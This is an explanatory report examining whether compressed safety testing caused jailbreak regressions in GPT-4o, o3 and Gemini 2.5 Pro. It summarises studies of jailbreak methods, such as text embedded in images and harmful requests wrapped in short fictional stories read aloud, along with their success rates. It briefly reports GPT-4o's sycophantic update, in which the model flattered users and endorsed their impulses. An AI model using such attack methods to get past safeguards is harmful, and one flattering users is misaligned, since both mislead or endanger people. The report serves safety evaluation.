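# Does shortened safety testing explain jailbreak weaknesses found after AI models launch?

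## What would it mean for short testing to cause a jailbreak regression?

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test each new model for safety before releasing it. They train the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building weapons or breaking into computers, and they check how well that training and the other protections around the model work. After the release, researchers and ordinary users try to get past the same protections, and some usually succeed.

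In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had sharply cut the time for safety testing. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the newer o3 had only days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester who called the change "reckless". Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to gains from automated testing. Similar complaints followed the releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When outsiders then got such models to produce forbidden content, rushed testing was an obvious explanation for why the models were easy to break.

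Shortened testing may explain jailbreak weaknesses in some releases. Checking this requires knowing which tests the company shortened, which safeguards outsiders got past, and what would have happened with more testing time.

### How developers protect and test a model

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce content or do tasks that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, so an attacker does not have to find a new jailbreak for each one.

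The safeguards come in layers. In refusal training, the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Many developers also add a safety classifier, a separate AI system that watches a conversation and blocks harmful requests or answers. Developers report on a model's tests and safeguards in a system card, which some companies call a model card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, describes two classifiers used in sequence for cybersecurity. A fast one determines whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second model works out which kind of threat the answer falls under and blocks the answer if the risk is high.

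An attack that works on the model alone may fail against the finished product because of the layers. Experts who tested GPT-5.5's biological safeguards jailbroke the model itself, but the classifier identified the serious jailbreaks, and the configuration that OpenAI launched blocked all the ones OpenAI had verified. This kind of testing, in which people or programs play the attacker, is called red teaming.

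Testers often work on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, which may differ from the version released. A former OpenAI employee criticised this practice in the Financial Times report, and OpenAI answered that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Later training can introduce a weakness that testing the earlier checkpoint would not expose, however long it lasted.

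### Capability evaluations and safeguard testing

"Safety testing" covers two different activities. A capability evaluation tests what dangerous things a model can do, and testers often run it with the safeguards off because a refusal would hide the capability being tested. Safeguard testing checks whether a model's protections hold when someone tries to defeat them.

Outside testers examined both GPT-5.5's capabilities and its safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tested two checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026, two weeks before the release on 23 April. OpenAI had disabled the content filters for these tests. The later checkpoint outscored all of SecureBio's human experts on tests of specialised biological knowledge. SecureBio did not systematically assess resistance to jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the cybersecurity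 safeguards. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that drew forbidden answers to every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final set-up because the version it received had a configuration problem.

If OpenAI had given SecureBio three days instead of a week, outsiders would have known less about GPT-5.5's biology capabilities, but the institute's jailbreak would still have taken six hours to develop. A report that a company cut its capability evaluations is therefore weak evidence about jailbreaks. Much of the complaint in the Financial Times concerned such evaluations, in which specialists train a model further on custom data to see whether it could help with biological weapons.

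Short testing could indirectly make a model easier to jailbreak. Developers use capability evaluations to decide how much protection a model needs, and OpenAI activates additional biological safeguards for models that it rates "High" in that domain. A hurried evaluation that underrated a model could leave it with fewer safeguards. This seems unlikely for OpenAI's recent models, at least in biology, because the company has rated one model after another "High" without waiting for definitive evidence that the rating is warranted.

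### What counts as a regression

A jailbreak regression occurs when a newer model is easier to jailbreak than its predecessor under the same attacks and scoring. Finding a jailbreak in a new model does not by itself show a regression. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested, but the effort required varied. Of two systems released six months apart, one took testers ten minutes and a publicly known attack, and the other took more than seven hours and a new attack. A first-day jailbreak is therefore hard to interpret until someone tries the same attack on the previous model.

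OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a regression in the strict sense. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into forbidden requests, gave the resulting prompts to its new GPT-5.2 models and their GPT-5.1 predecessors, and used the same automated graders to check whether the answers broke its policies. The share of acceptable responses fell from 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.878 for GPT-5.2 Instant (figures repeated in Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*), so attacks succeeded about 2 per cent of the time on the older model and 12 per cent on the newer. Both rates overstate how often such attacks work in general, because OpenAI had removed the prompts that all its models consistently withstood. OpenAI traced some of the failures to grading errors. The rest appeared to be a real regression in requests for help with illicit activity, which the company said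 it would investigate for future updates. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, did better than its predecessor on the same test.

Models must be scored the same way because different measures can give very different results. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce a harmful answer, and the answer rate is the share that produce any answer, even a useless or harmless one. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a study of four generations of Google's Gemma models, compares the two. Counting every non-refusal as a success overstated the harm by a factor of two to three for attacks evolved against the model itself, and by six to sixteen for attacks carried over from another generation. If an older model were scored by attack success rate and a newer one by answer rate, the results would show a large regression even if the models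 were equally vulnerable. Developers' own figures can mislead in a similar way over time. OpenAI replaced its jailbreak benchmark with a harder one before GPT-5.4, so a lower score after the change would not by itself mean that the model was easier to jailbreak.

The old and new models must also face the same attacks, and a single attack that works on the new model but fails on the old one is not enough to show a regression. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 small models from 25 collections of training data. For each collection, they ran pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, three times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. They then gave each resulting model the same refusal training twice, with the examples in a different order. Across some 3,200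 jailbreak prompts, two models from the same pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. For models from separate runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811. The attack template that worked best on one model was also the best on a model from another run in only 27 per cent of pairs.

A commercial successor usually differs from its predecessor by much more than a random seed, so some attacks will probably work only on the newer model and others only on the older, even where the two are equally robust overall. The tested models had one billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models, and no safety classifiers around them, so the numbers may not apply to commercial models. A fair comparison still needs many attacks, including those that outsiders first found on the old model.

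In broad comparisons, newer models have sometimes been easier to jailbreak than their predecessors. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 prompts to two generations of four model families and had people rate the answers. Attack success rose from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5, but fell in the other two families. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found a higher success rate for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5, although the program that generated the attacks had changed between rounds. Regressions do happen, but neither study measured how long the developers had tested their models.

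### Four conditions for blaming the clock

For short testing to have caused a jailbreak regression, four things must all be true:

1. The testing window, meaning the time between testers receiving a model and its release, was shorter for the relevant tests.
2. The weakness was new, or worse than in the previous model.
3. More time would have revealed it.
4. The developer would then have fixed it or held the release.

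The claim is true only if all four conditions hold. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of each condition, given that the earlier ones hold, should therefore be only about 41 per cent confident of the claim (0.8⁴).

Suppose a company replaces its model Alder with a model called Birch. Testers had eight weeks with Alder but only one with Birch, and days after launch outsiders publish a jailbreak that gets harmful answers from Birch in 30 of 100 attempts. The shorter testing is a plausible cause, but that depends on which tests were cut and whether Alder has the same weakness. If the seven lost weeks all belonged to biologists measuring what Birch knows, while the red team kept its usual schedule, the cut removed work that would not have found the jailbreak. If the same attack also succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts on Alder, Birch inherited the weakness from a model that had eight weeks of testing.

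Suppose instead that the attack works on Alder only 5 times in 100, but it relies on spoken requests and the company's test plan contained only written ones. Seven more weeks of written tests would have missed it. Finally, the red team may have reported the jailbreak on its second day, and managers may have decided to launch on schedule. More time would have added detail about a problem they already knew about. The everyday claim holds only if the red team itself lost the seven weeks, Birch really is worse than Alder, the team would probably have found this attack in the time it lost, and the company usually acted on such findings.

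OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how the last two conditions can fail. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. This was not a jailbreak, but the same reasoning applies. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before deployment and that its existing evaluations generally looked good. Running the same evaluations for another month would presumably have produced similar results. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in a small trial liked it. The company could see the problem within about two days of the full rollout, which suggests that the lack of relevant tests and enough users mattered more than the length of testing.

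OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections against misuse for cyberattacks and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. The company also reran jailbreaks from previous testing periods against the new model, a practice that its *Safety overview* (2026) calls regression testing. Rerunning stored attacks should take far less time than inventing new ones, so even a short testing period leaves time to catch the return of an old weakness, though not necessarily to discover a new attack.

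Several other explanations compete with short testing, and more than one can apply to the same release. A model that accepts speech or images gives attackers a channel that its text-only predecessor did not have. A developer may also want its model to refuse less, as when OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.5's safety training on cybersecurity to reduce unnecessary refusals, and the model may then give some harmful answers too. Training for another purpose, such as making a model more agreeable, can also weaken its refusals. The developer may have known of the weakness and released the model anyway. Finally, a launch brings far more scrutiny from curious users and from researchers with an incentive to look, such as those OpenAI admitted to a bounty programme for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5. They can find more weaknesses even in a model that is no weaker than the last.

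## How much was testing shortened, and which tests?

Short testing can explain a jailbreak regression only if the company cut time from tests that could have found the jailbreak. Public evidence of such cuts comes mostly from news reports about three releases: OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (April 2025). For the OpenAI releases, people close to the testing told reporters how little time they had. Google's critics objected that the company published its safety results late and gave a government tester access only after launch, but neither complaint was about the length of its internal testing.

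### GPT-4o: one week for catastrophic-risk tests

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed a set of safety evaluations of GPT-4o into a single week. Its sources were three people familiar with the matter, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. They said members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry so that OpenAI could meet the May launch date its leaders had set. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before it began testing the model.

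The evaluations were part of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for catastrophic risks. OpenAI defined catastrophic risks as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. Fortune (2025) gives the examples of a model that helps someone create a biological weapon, assists hackers, or improves itself and escapes human control.

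According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company measured biological risk by asking experts and novices questions about creating a biological threat. It randomly assigned them help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of the model trained to answer such questions without refusing. To measure hacking skill, OpenAI gave GPT-4o 172 challenges from hacking competitions. With ten attempts at each, the model solved 19 per cent of those at high-school level and none at college level.

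These are capability evaluations, so another month would mainly have given OpenAI a more precise measure of what GPT-4o could do. OpenAI said at launch that it had tested versions from before and after it added safety mitigations, so the week of testing may also have produced some evidence about refusals, though it was not meant to find ways around them.

OpenAI did not deny that the evaluations took one week. A representative of its preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its approach. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the launch had been stressful for OpenAI's teams but the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", and that it would allocate more time in future.

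The representative also described preparations that make the week look less hasty. The team held dry runs in the weeks before and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it agreed on a fallback plan with OpenAI's leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the team found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested, so the week cannot have been the only testing of GPT-4o. According to the system card, OpenAI ran Preparedness evaluations throughout training and finished with a "final sweep" before launch, which was probably the compressed week.

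Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) gave a harsher account in Fortune, in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*. One of their sources said teams had nine days for safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. Safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time, but she said the date could not change. OpenAI wanted to present GPT-4o on 13 May, a day before Google's developer conference. They reported that the testing was not entirely finished or verified at launch, although the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe to release. This conflicts with the representative's statement that a week was enough to complete the tests.

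According to the same source, a safety researcher later found that GPT-4o might exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, a model's ability to change people's views or get them to do something. OpenAI blamed a flaw in the later tests and stood by its "medium" rating. If the researcher was right, the hurried evaluation underestimated the model's persuasiveness, and under its own rules OpenAI should have held GPT-4o back until added protections lowered the risk. Those protections would not necessarily have made the model harder to jailbreak.

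The source did not define "safety assessments", so the nine days may have covered safeguard testing too. But persuasion is one of the risks OpenAI measures under the Preparedness Framework, and the dates fit the Post's story, so both articles probably describe the same evaluations.

### GPT-4o's red team had months

OpenAI's outside red team had a much longer schedule. More than 100 people from 29 countries tested GPT-4o in four phases between early March and late June 2024. In the first phase, 10 people tested early checkpoints in single-exchange conversations. In the second, 30 people tested checkpoints with early safety mitigations, using images and longer conversations as well. In the third, 65 people tested later checkpoints and release candidates, which had improved mitigations. In the fourth, 65 people spoke to the final candidates in real time through the iPhone app.

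OpenAI asked these testers to look for new capabilities and risks and to stress-test the mitigations, especially those for speech. It turned their findings into repeatable tests and, in some cases, used them to generate more data. Much of this work was safeguard testing, and about ten of the roughly sixteen weeks came before the launch. The system card doesn't date the individual phases, but OpenAI's launch announcement already mentioned more than 70 outside experts, so much of the work was probably done by then.

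The schedule ran past the launch date, but GPT-4o launched in May with text output only. OpenAI held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, so red teamers who tested speech in June were working on a feature that the general public did not yet have. Haste in May is therefore a poor explanation for the attacks on GPT-4o's voice mode that outsiders later published.

How much testing the text safeguards received is less clear. The red team concentrated on speech and built on OpenAI's earlier work with GPT-4 and its image-reading version. OpenAI also evaluated text and images and found no new risks, but it did not report how the red teamers divided their time. Text was the first part of GPT-4o to launch, and it may have received only a small share of the attention. That would be a reason to suspect hurried testing if someone found a new text jailbreak, although neither the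 Post's sources nor Fortune's complained specifically about red teaming.

Later coverage no longer distinguished between the two kinds of test. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch deadline* (2024) reported that OpenAI had "condensed its safety testing into a single week". Readers could easily conclude that the red team also had only a week.

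The Fortune article contains another complaint, about o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in preview in September 2024. According to one source, many teams under Murati thought the model was not ready, and some staff thought it was not safe enough, but chief executive Sam Altman insisted on a quick release. OpenAI's post-training team, which normally finishes its work before a launch, was still working on o1 afterward. Post-training makes a trained model's answers more helpful and safer, and it is the stage at which developers teach the model to refuse harmful requests, so this complaint bears more directly on jailbreaks than the one about GPT-4o. The sources gave no figure for testing time. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, who sit on the safety committee of OpenAI's board, replied that the release had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations".

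### o3: days where GPT-4 had months

Held had promised more time for future evaluations, but nine months later, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was allowing less. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces the article, in which Cristina Criddle drew on eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. They said that the tests had become less thorough, with too little time and too few resources to identify and reduce risks. OpenAI hoped to release o3 as early as the following week, and some testers had less than a week for their checks, compared with six months for GPT-4.

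OpenAI credited automation for the shorter timetable and said it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. The reduction itself is fairly certain, because the company agreed that testing had become shorter and disputed only that it had become worse. Other outlets add little evidence because Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, and The Decoder both summarised the Financial Times without sources of their own.

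The size of the reduction is less clear, because the two figures measure different things. Outsiders tested GPT-4 over a period of six months, while some testers had less than a week with o3. Such figures can differ widely even for one model. GPT-4o had about ten weeks of red teaming before launch, but a week for its last catastrophic-risk tests. A fair comparison would need the whole testing period for o3, which the Financial Times did not report.

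GPT-4's six months of testing also involved less work than it might seem. For *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the 50 outside experts who tested the model. Each spent 10 to 40 hours on it over several months, for a total of 500 to 2,000 hours. Fifty people working full time could do 2,000 hours in a week. Part of that work did not test safeguards. Lauren Kahn, a security researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do*, that she had spent about 10 hours with GPT-4, largely on a "non-safety" version.

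The long schedule gave OpenAI time to use the experts' findings to retrain GPT-4, and Lauren Kahn and other security testers noticed that its answers became considerably safer over the period. Fifty people working full time could have worked the same number of hours in a week, but OpenAI would have had hardly any time to retrain the model and let them test it again.

The best support for blaming jailbreak weaknesses on short testing is a remark by one GPT-4 tester, who told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A test lasting a few days might well have missed them, and a difficult jailbreak could plausibly take as long to find.

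The remark is still weak evidence. It comes from one anonymous person and concerns GPT-4's capabilities, not how well its safeguards held. The article also does not explain why the discovery took two months. It may have needed a lot of work, in which case a short testing window would have prevented it. Or the right specialist may not have tried the right question until the second month, in which case a better-organised week might have been enough. Murgia's figures make this second explanation a real possibility, because a tester who spread 40 hours evenly over six months would have spent only about 13 hours with GPT-4 by the end of the second month.

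The article's more specific complaints are about matters other than the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI had committed to testing specially trained versions of its models for misuse, but the Financial Times reported that it had done so only to a limited extent and with an older model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned that companies that skip such tests may underestimate the worst risks of their models.

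The complaint that OpenAI tested checkpoints instead of final models is more relevant, since later training can weaken a safeguard. But this practice began before testing was shortened. GPT-4 was tested for six months, and the outside group that tested it for dangerous autonomous abilities did not have the final version either. If testers worked on checkpoints under both long and short schedules, that alone cannot explain why a newer model would be easier to jailbreak than an older one.

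METR, an outside organisation that tested o3, wrote that it had conducted its evaluation "in a relatively short time" and had used only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's* reported that METR expected o3 could score higher with more effort.

This is stronger evidence of rushed testing than an anonymous complaint, but it again concerns capabilities. METR's website describes its model evaluations as tests of autonomous capabilities. With more time, METR might have found that o3 could complete harder tasks, but not that a user could talk the model out of a refusal. The difference is easy to miss because the opening of TechCrunch's story, which Nana Bianca's website reposted, refers to a "red teaming benchmark".

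OpenAI tested o3 against known jailbreaks, and the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports the share of answers that were not unsafe. On jailbreaks collected from human red teamers, o3 scored 1 and its predecessor o1 scored 0.97. On StrongReject, an academic collection of common jailbreaks, both scored 0.97. Whatever testing OpenAI cut, it kept these tests, and o3 did no worse on them than o1.

Finding new attacks, however, requires people or programs to search for them, and a shorter testing period would presumably hurt this search most. The Financial Times did not report whether the testers who had less than a week were searching for new attacks or measuring capabilities, so its article doesn't show whether OpenAI shortened the tests that matter most for jailbreaks.

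### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out that this appeared to break several promises. Google had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports, including safety evaluations, on its major new models, and had made similar commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, said on 2 April that the company had carried out "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release and that a report would follow.

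Google published a six-page model card in mid-April, three weeks after the release, and a longer report in late June. One governance expert called the model card "meager" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust' over delayed Gemini*).

The date of a model card is poor evidence of how long testing took. A company can finish its tests and write them up later, or test for a week and publish on launch day. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card on 8 August 2024, twelve weeks after the launch and four times as late as Google's, although its red team had started work two months before the launch. Some critics took Google's missing card as a sign of haste, including Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. He argued that companies which fail to keep even their basic safety and transparency commitments are "clearly releasing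 models too quickly". He may be right about the companies' priorities.

Google also shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute only after launch, the company told Time magazine in August 2025. It said it had also shared the model with outside experts, including the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The lack of earlier access could have mattered for jailbreaks, since the institute also tests safeguards. But it doesn't show how long Google's own testers worked on the model, which may have been a week or months. METR and Apollo Research likewise began assessing GPT-4o only after its text version was out, when more than two months of red teaming had already taken place.

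On 29 August 2025 the activist group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 UK lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish its safety evaluations on a set timetable, name the outside testers of each release, and give the exact testing timelines. Outsiders would need those timelines to judge whether Google had hurried its testing.

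Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments. A spokesperson said that the UK institute and other outside testers were among those who checked its models for safety, including Gemini 2.5. The spokesperson gave no dates for any testing, including the institute's, so the statement is compatible with what Google told Time.

### The evidence for each release

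| Release | What the sources reported | Kind of test | Strength of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week, or nine days according to Kahn and colleagues, for safety evaluations; red teaming from March to June | Capability evaluations squeezed; safeguard testing much longer | Strong: OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed the week |
| o1, September 2024 | Launch over staff objections; safety refinement continued afterwards | Post-training, with no figure for testing time | Weak: anonymous sources in one article |
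| o3, April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers, against six months for GPT-4 | Capability evaluations; effect on safeguard testing unknown | Strong that testing became shorter: eight anonymous people, METR's statement and OpenAI's reply |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Model card three weeks after release; UK institute had access only after launch | Publication and outside access | Strong on both points; no evidence about the length of internal testing |

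## What weaknesses were found in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro after launch, and were they new?

Shortened testing can explain a jailbreak regression only if one occurred, and a jailbreak on launch day is weak evidence that it did. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute said that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test. If attackers break every model that has become weaker and 99 per cent of those that have not, a successful attack should raise a pre-launch estimate of the chance of a regression from 30 per cent to only 30.2 per cent.

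A newer model may not start out more resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessor. Davies said that resistance had improved mainly because developers had put effort and money into it, and that he had seen no evidence that smarter models were the main cause.

### GPT-4o: typed requests and images

The most useful comparison for GPT-4o appeared about a month after its launch. In *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o*, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) sent the same prompts to GPT-4o and GPT-4V, an earlier version of GPT-4 that also reads images. They used 2,000 plain harmful requests, another 520 that they also disguised with published jailbreak methods, and 2,180 prompts that combined text with an image.

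GPT-4o was still easy to jailbreak with typed text, but these attacks generally worked less often on it than on its predecessor, GPT-4V. Six jailbreak templates that had circulated on the internet never worked. They did worse than the same requests with no disguise, which suggests that OpenAI had taught its models or filters to recognise them. Text that a program had optimised against Llama 2, an open model from Meta, also succeeded less often on GPT-4o. The only exception was a method that rewrites a request to make it more persuasive. One of the study's graders put its success rate at 62.2 per cent on GPT-4V and 62.7 per cent on GPT-4o.

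The results for plain requests, with no jailbreak added, depend heavily on the grader. Ying and colleagues scored every answer separately with a search for stock refusal phrases, a safety classifier called Llama Guard, ChatGPT, and GPT-4o itself. The attack success rate against GPT-4V for plain requests about illegal activity was 0.6 per cent according to Llama Guard and 71.5 per cent according to ChatGPT, for the same answers. ChatGPT sometimes counted a bare apology as a successful attack. GPT-4o was safer than GPT-4V on all 16 topics by ChatGPT's scores, but less safe on 15 and equal on the other by its own scores.

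Ying and colleagues trusted the GPT-4o grader most because it was given the request as well as the answer. GPT-4o was also grading its own answers, which could have biased its scores. If it graded its own answers too leniently, the true gap between the models would be larger than the study found. The table shows average success rates across topics, based on that grader's scores.

| Test | GPT-4V | GPT-4o |
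|---|---|---|
| Plain typed requests, 16 topics | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Harmful text placed inside a picture, 10 topics | 7.8% | 24.0% |
| Picture of the subject with key words added, 8 topics | 8.0% | 19.7% |

The last row excludes five topics, such as legal and financial advice, on which the grader counted most answers from both models as successes. Ying and colleagues point out that many of the requests on such topics were hardly harmful.

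The doubled rate for plain requests means that GPT-4o's refusals had become less reliable, but this isn't strictly a jailbreak regression because nobody was trying to get round the safeguards. The image results are closer to a jailbreak regression. The attack that places text inside a picture succeeded three times as often on the newer model, even though both models accepted images and received the same prompts, and the same grader scored the answers.

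Ying and colleagues nevertheless call both image attacks largely ineffective, because typing the request often worked at least as well. This was true of GPT-4V in the text-in-picture test, where typed requests succeeded 14.6 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as the same requests in pictures. On GPT-4o, however, pictures worked more often than typing, at 24.0 per cent against 16.2 per cent. GPT-4o's safeguards against text in pictures were apparently weaker than GPT-4V's. The researchers suspect the cause was GPT-4o's use of a single network to process text, images and sound, but they did not test this.

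This is the best evidence of a jailbreak regression in GPT-4o, though it comes from a single study. Ying and colleagues used a preview version of GPT-4V, which may have been weaker or stronger than the last version before GPT-4o. OpenAI can also change the safeguards around its models at any time.

Lack of time probably does not explain why OpenAI missed the image weakness. Other researchers had described both image attacks in 2023 and published collections of prompts. A company could run about 2,000 existing prompts on the old and new models in very little time, and OpenAI's outside red team spent part of its months of testing on images. OpenAI reported finding no new risks from images, so either it did not use these collections or it did not consider the higher success rates a new risk.

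### GPT-4o: attacks by voice

GPT-4o's most publicised new feature was natural spoken conversation. Within three weeks of the launch, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported what they called the first systematic test of voice attacks on the model, in *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*. They chose 30 forbidden questions, five on each of six topics such as fraud and hate speech. A laptop played the questions in a synthetic voice to the ChatGPT app on a phone about 10 centimetres away, and two of the researchers judged whether the app had answered. The study took ten days and about 1,000 conversations.

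When the laptop played the questions alone, the app answered 7 of the 30, or 23 per cent. The researchers then added five text jailbreaks that had worked well on earlier models, but these succeeded in only 5 of 150 attempts, or 3 per cent. Each jailbreak took almost three minutes to read aloud, and a pause in the reading sometimes triggered a reply before the recording had reached the question. The app gave a short refusal to most of the other attempts, even when the researchers attached the jailbreak to a simple sum instead of a forbidden question.

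Finally, the researchers put each question inside a short story that took about eight seconds to say. With three versions of the story, the app answered in 70 of 90 attempts, or 78 per cent. The rate ranged from 47 per cent for pornography to 93 per cent for fraud. A version in Chinese worked about as well as the same story in English.

These figures don't show a regression, because Shen and colleagues did not attack an earlier voice mode in the same way. A smaller test by Ying and colleagues compares speech with typing. They turned 40 requests into 200 recordings, some plain and some using jailbreak methods. The two best methods succeeded on 80 and 85 per cent of requests when spoken, against 88 and 90 per cent when typed (the paper's text and table give different figures for one of the typed results). The other two methods failed on every spoken request, because they relied on strings of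 symbols that are lost when read aloud. Spoken attacks worked slightly less well than typed ones in this test, although Ying and colleagues describe audio as a new way to attack GPT-4o.

Both teams almost certainly tested the old voice mode, though they believed they were testing GPT-4o's new one, in which the model processes audio directly. OpenAI explained when it announced GPT-4o that the existing voice mode used three models in sequence. The first turned the user's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and the third turned the reply into speech.

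Two days after the announcement, Willison (2024) pointed out in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet* that the release did not include the new voice features. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI delays ChatGPT’s advanced voice mode upgrade* (2024) reported that the old system was still in place in late June, and described a voice option that "simply reads out the chatbot's responses". Both teams had finished their tests by then.

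One of Shen and colleagues' own results fits this explanation. They played the 30 plain questions in neutral, female and male synthetic voices, and the success rate on each topic was the same for all three. We would expect this if the app passed only the words to GPT-4o. It isn't proof, since a model that received the audio might also respond the same way to all three voices.

If the teams did use the old system, GPT-4o received their spoken attacks as text, and the fictional stories were text jailbreaks that the researchers had dictated instead of typed. Neither speaking to the model nor using fiction was new. Users could already talk to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the same chain of models, and *LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists role play among the earliest jailbreak methods. The 78 per cent success rate shows that GPT-4o was vulnerable to fiction, but it shows little about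 the new voice mode, and GPT-4 might have done just as badly.

### How OpenAI tested the new voice mode

OpenAI's system card describes tests of the voice mode that users received later. OpenAI converted the prompts from its existing written safety tests into synthetic speech, played them to GPT-4o and scored transcripts of its spoken answers. The main results table in the card's PDF gives 95 per cent safe answers for typed prompts and 93 per cent for spoken ones. The PDF's appendix and the web version, published under the same date, give 99 and 100 per cent. On either set of figures, GPT-4o was about as safe with spoken prompts as with typed ones.

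OpenAI also compared synthetic system voices with 27 English voice samples from speakers in many countries, and found that the model's refusals did not vary with the speaker's voice. A safety classifier added protection by checking conversation transcripts and blocking the most serious kinds of content.

These results show that refusals learned from text carried over to speech. They are weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because the card doesn't give a success rate for jailbreak attempts, whether spoken or typed. OpenAI also acknowledged several limits of its method:

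- Synthetic speech can garble prompts that contain equations, code or symbols.
- It doesn't reproduce the range of tones and emotions in real speech.
- It lacks background noise and people talking over one another.
- A transcript of the answer leaves out sound effects and changes of voice.

The outside red team's live conversations with GPT-4o covered some of these gaps. Between them, the red teamers and OpenAI's testers noticed that poor sound quality, background noise, echoes and interruptions while the model was speaking could weaken its safeguards. OpenAI called this evidence anecdotal and listed the problem among those for which its protections were "nascent or still in development".

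A developer can miss a weakness in a new channel by not testing it, as in the Alder and Birch example, or by testing it with unsuitable material. OpenAI tested speech, but its measured results came mostly from clean recordings of prompts written to be read. Another month of the same tests would have made the scores more precise but would not have added noise, interruptions or emotion.

Shen and colleagues probably tested the old voice mode, but their results show how misleading it can be to test speech with converted text. Well-known text jailbreaks read aloud succeeded only 3 per cent of the time, so a tester who used nothing else might have concluded that speech was safe. Prompts written to be spoken succeeded 78 per cent of the time with the same questions and the same app. The researchers ran all of these tests in ten days, so even a fairly short testing window would have been long enough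 to find the weakness with the right prompts.

Time did matter for fixing what the testers found. An early version of GPT-4o correctly refused to identify people by their voices 83 per cent of the time, and the released version did so 98 per cent of the time. When asked to judge a speaker's personal traits, such as intelligence or accent, the early version responded appropriately 60 per cent of the time, and the released version 84 per cent. These problems were specific to audio, and OpenAI had months to train the model to handle them.

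In June 2024 OpenAI also postponed a small trial of the voice mode by at least a month, partly to improve "the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content", according to a statement reproduced by 9to5Google (2024). Shen and colleagues had told OpenAI about their attack before publishing it in May, so the company knew about it before the trial began.

One study found that GPT-4o had a new or worse weakness to jailbreaks that use images. Typed jailbreaks mostly worked less well on it than on earlier models. It's still unclear whether speech brought a new or worse weakness, because the two studies that attracted attention tested neither the new voice mode nor the old voice mode with an earlier model.

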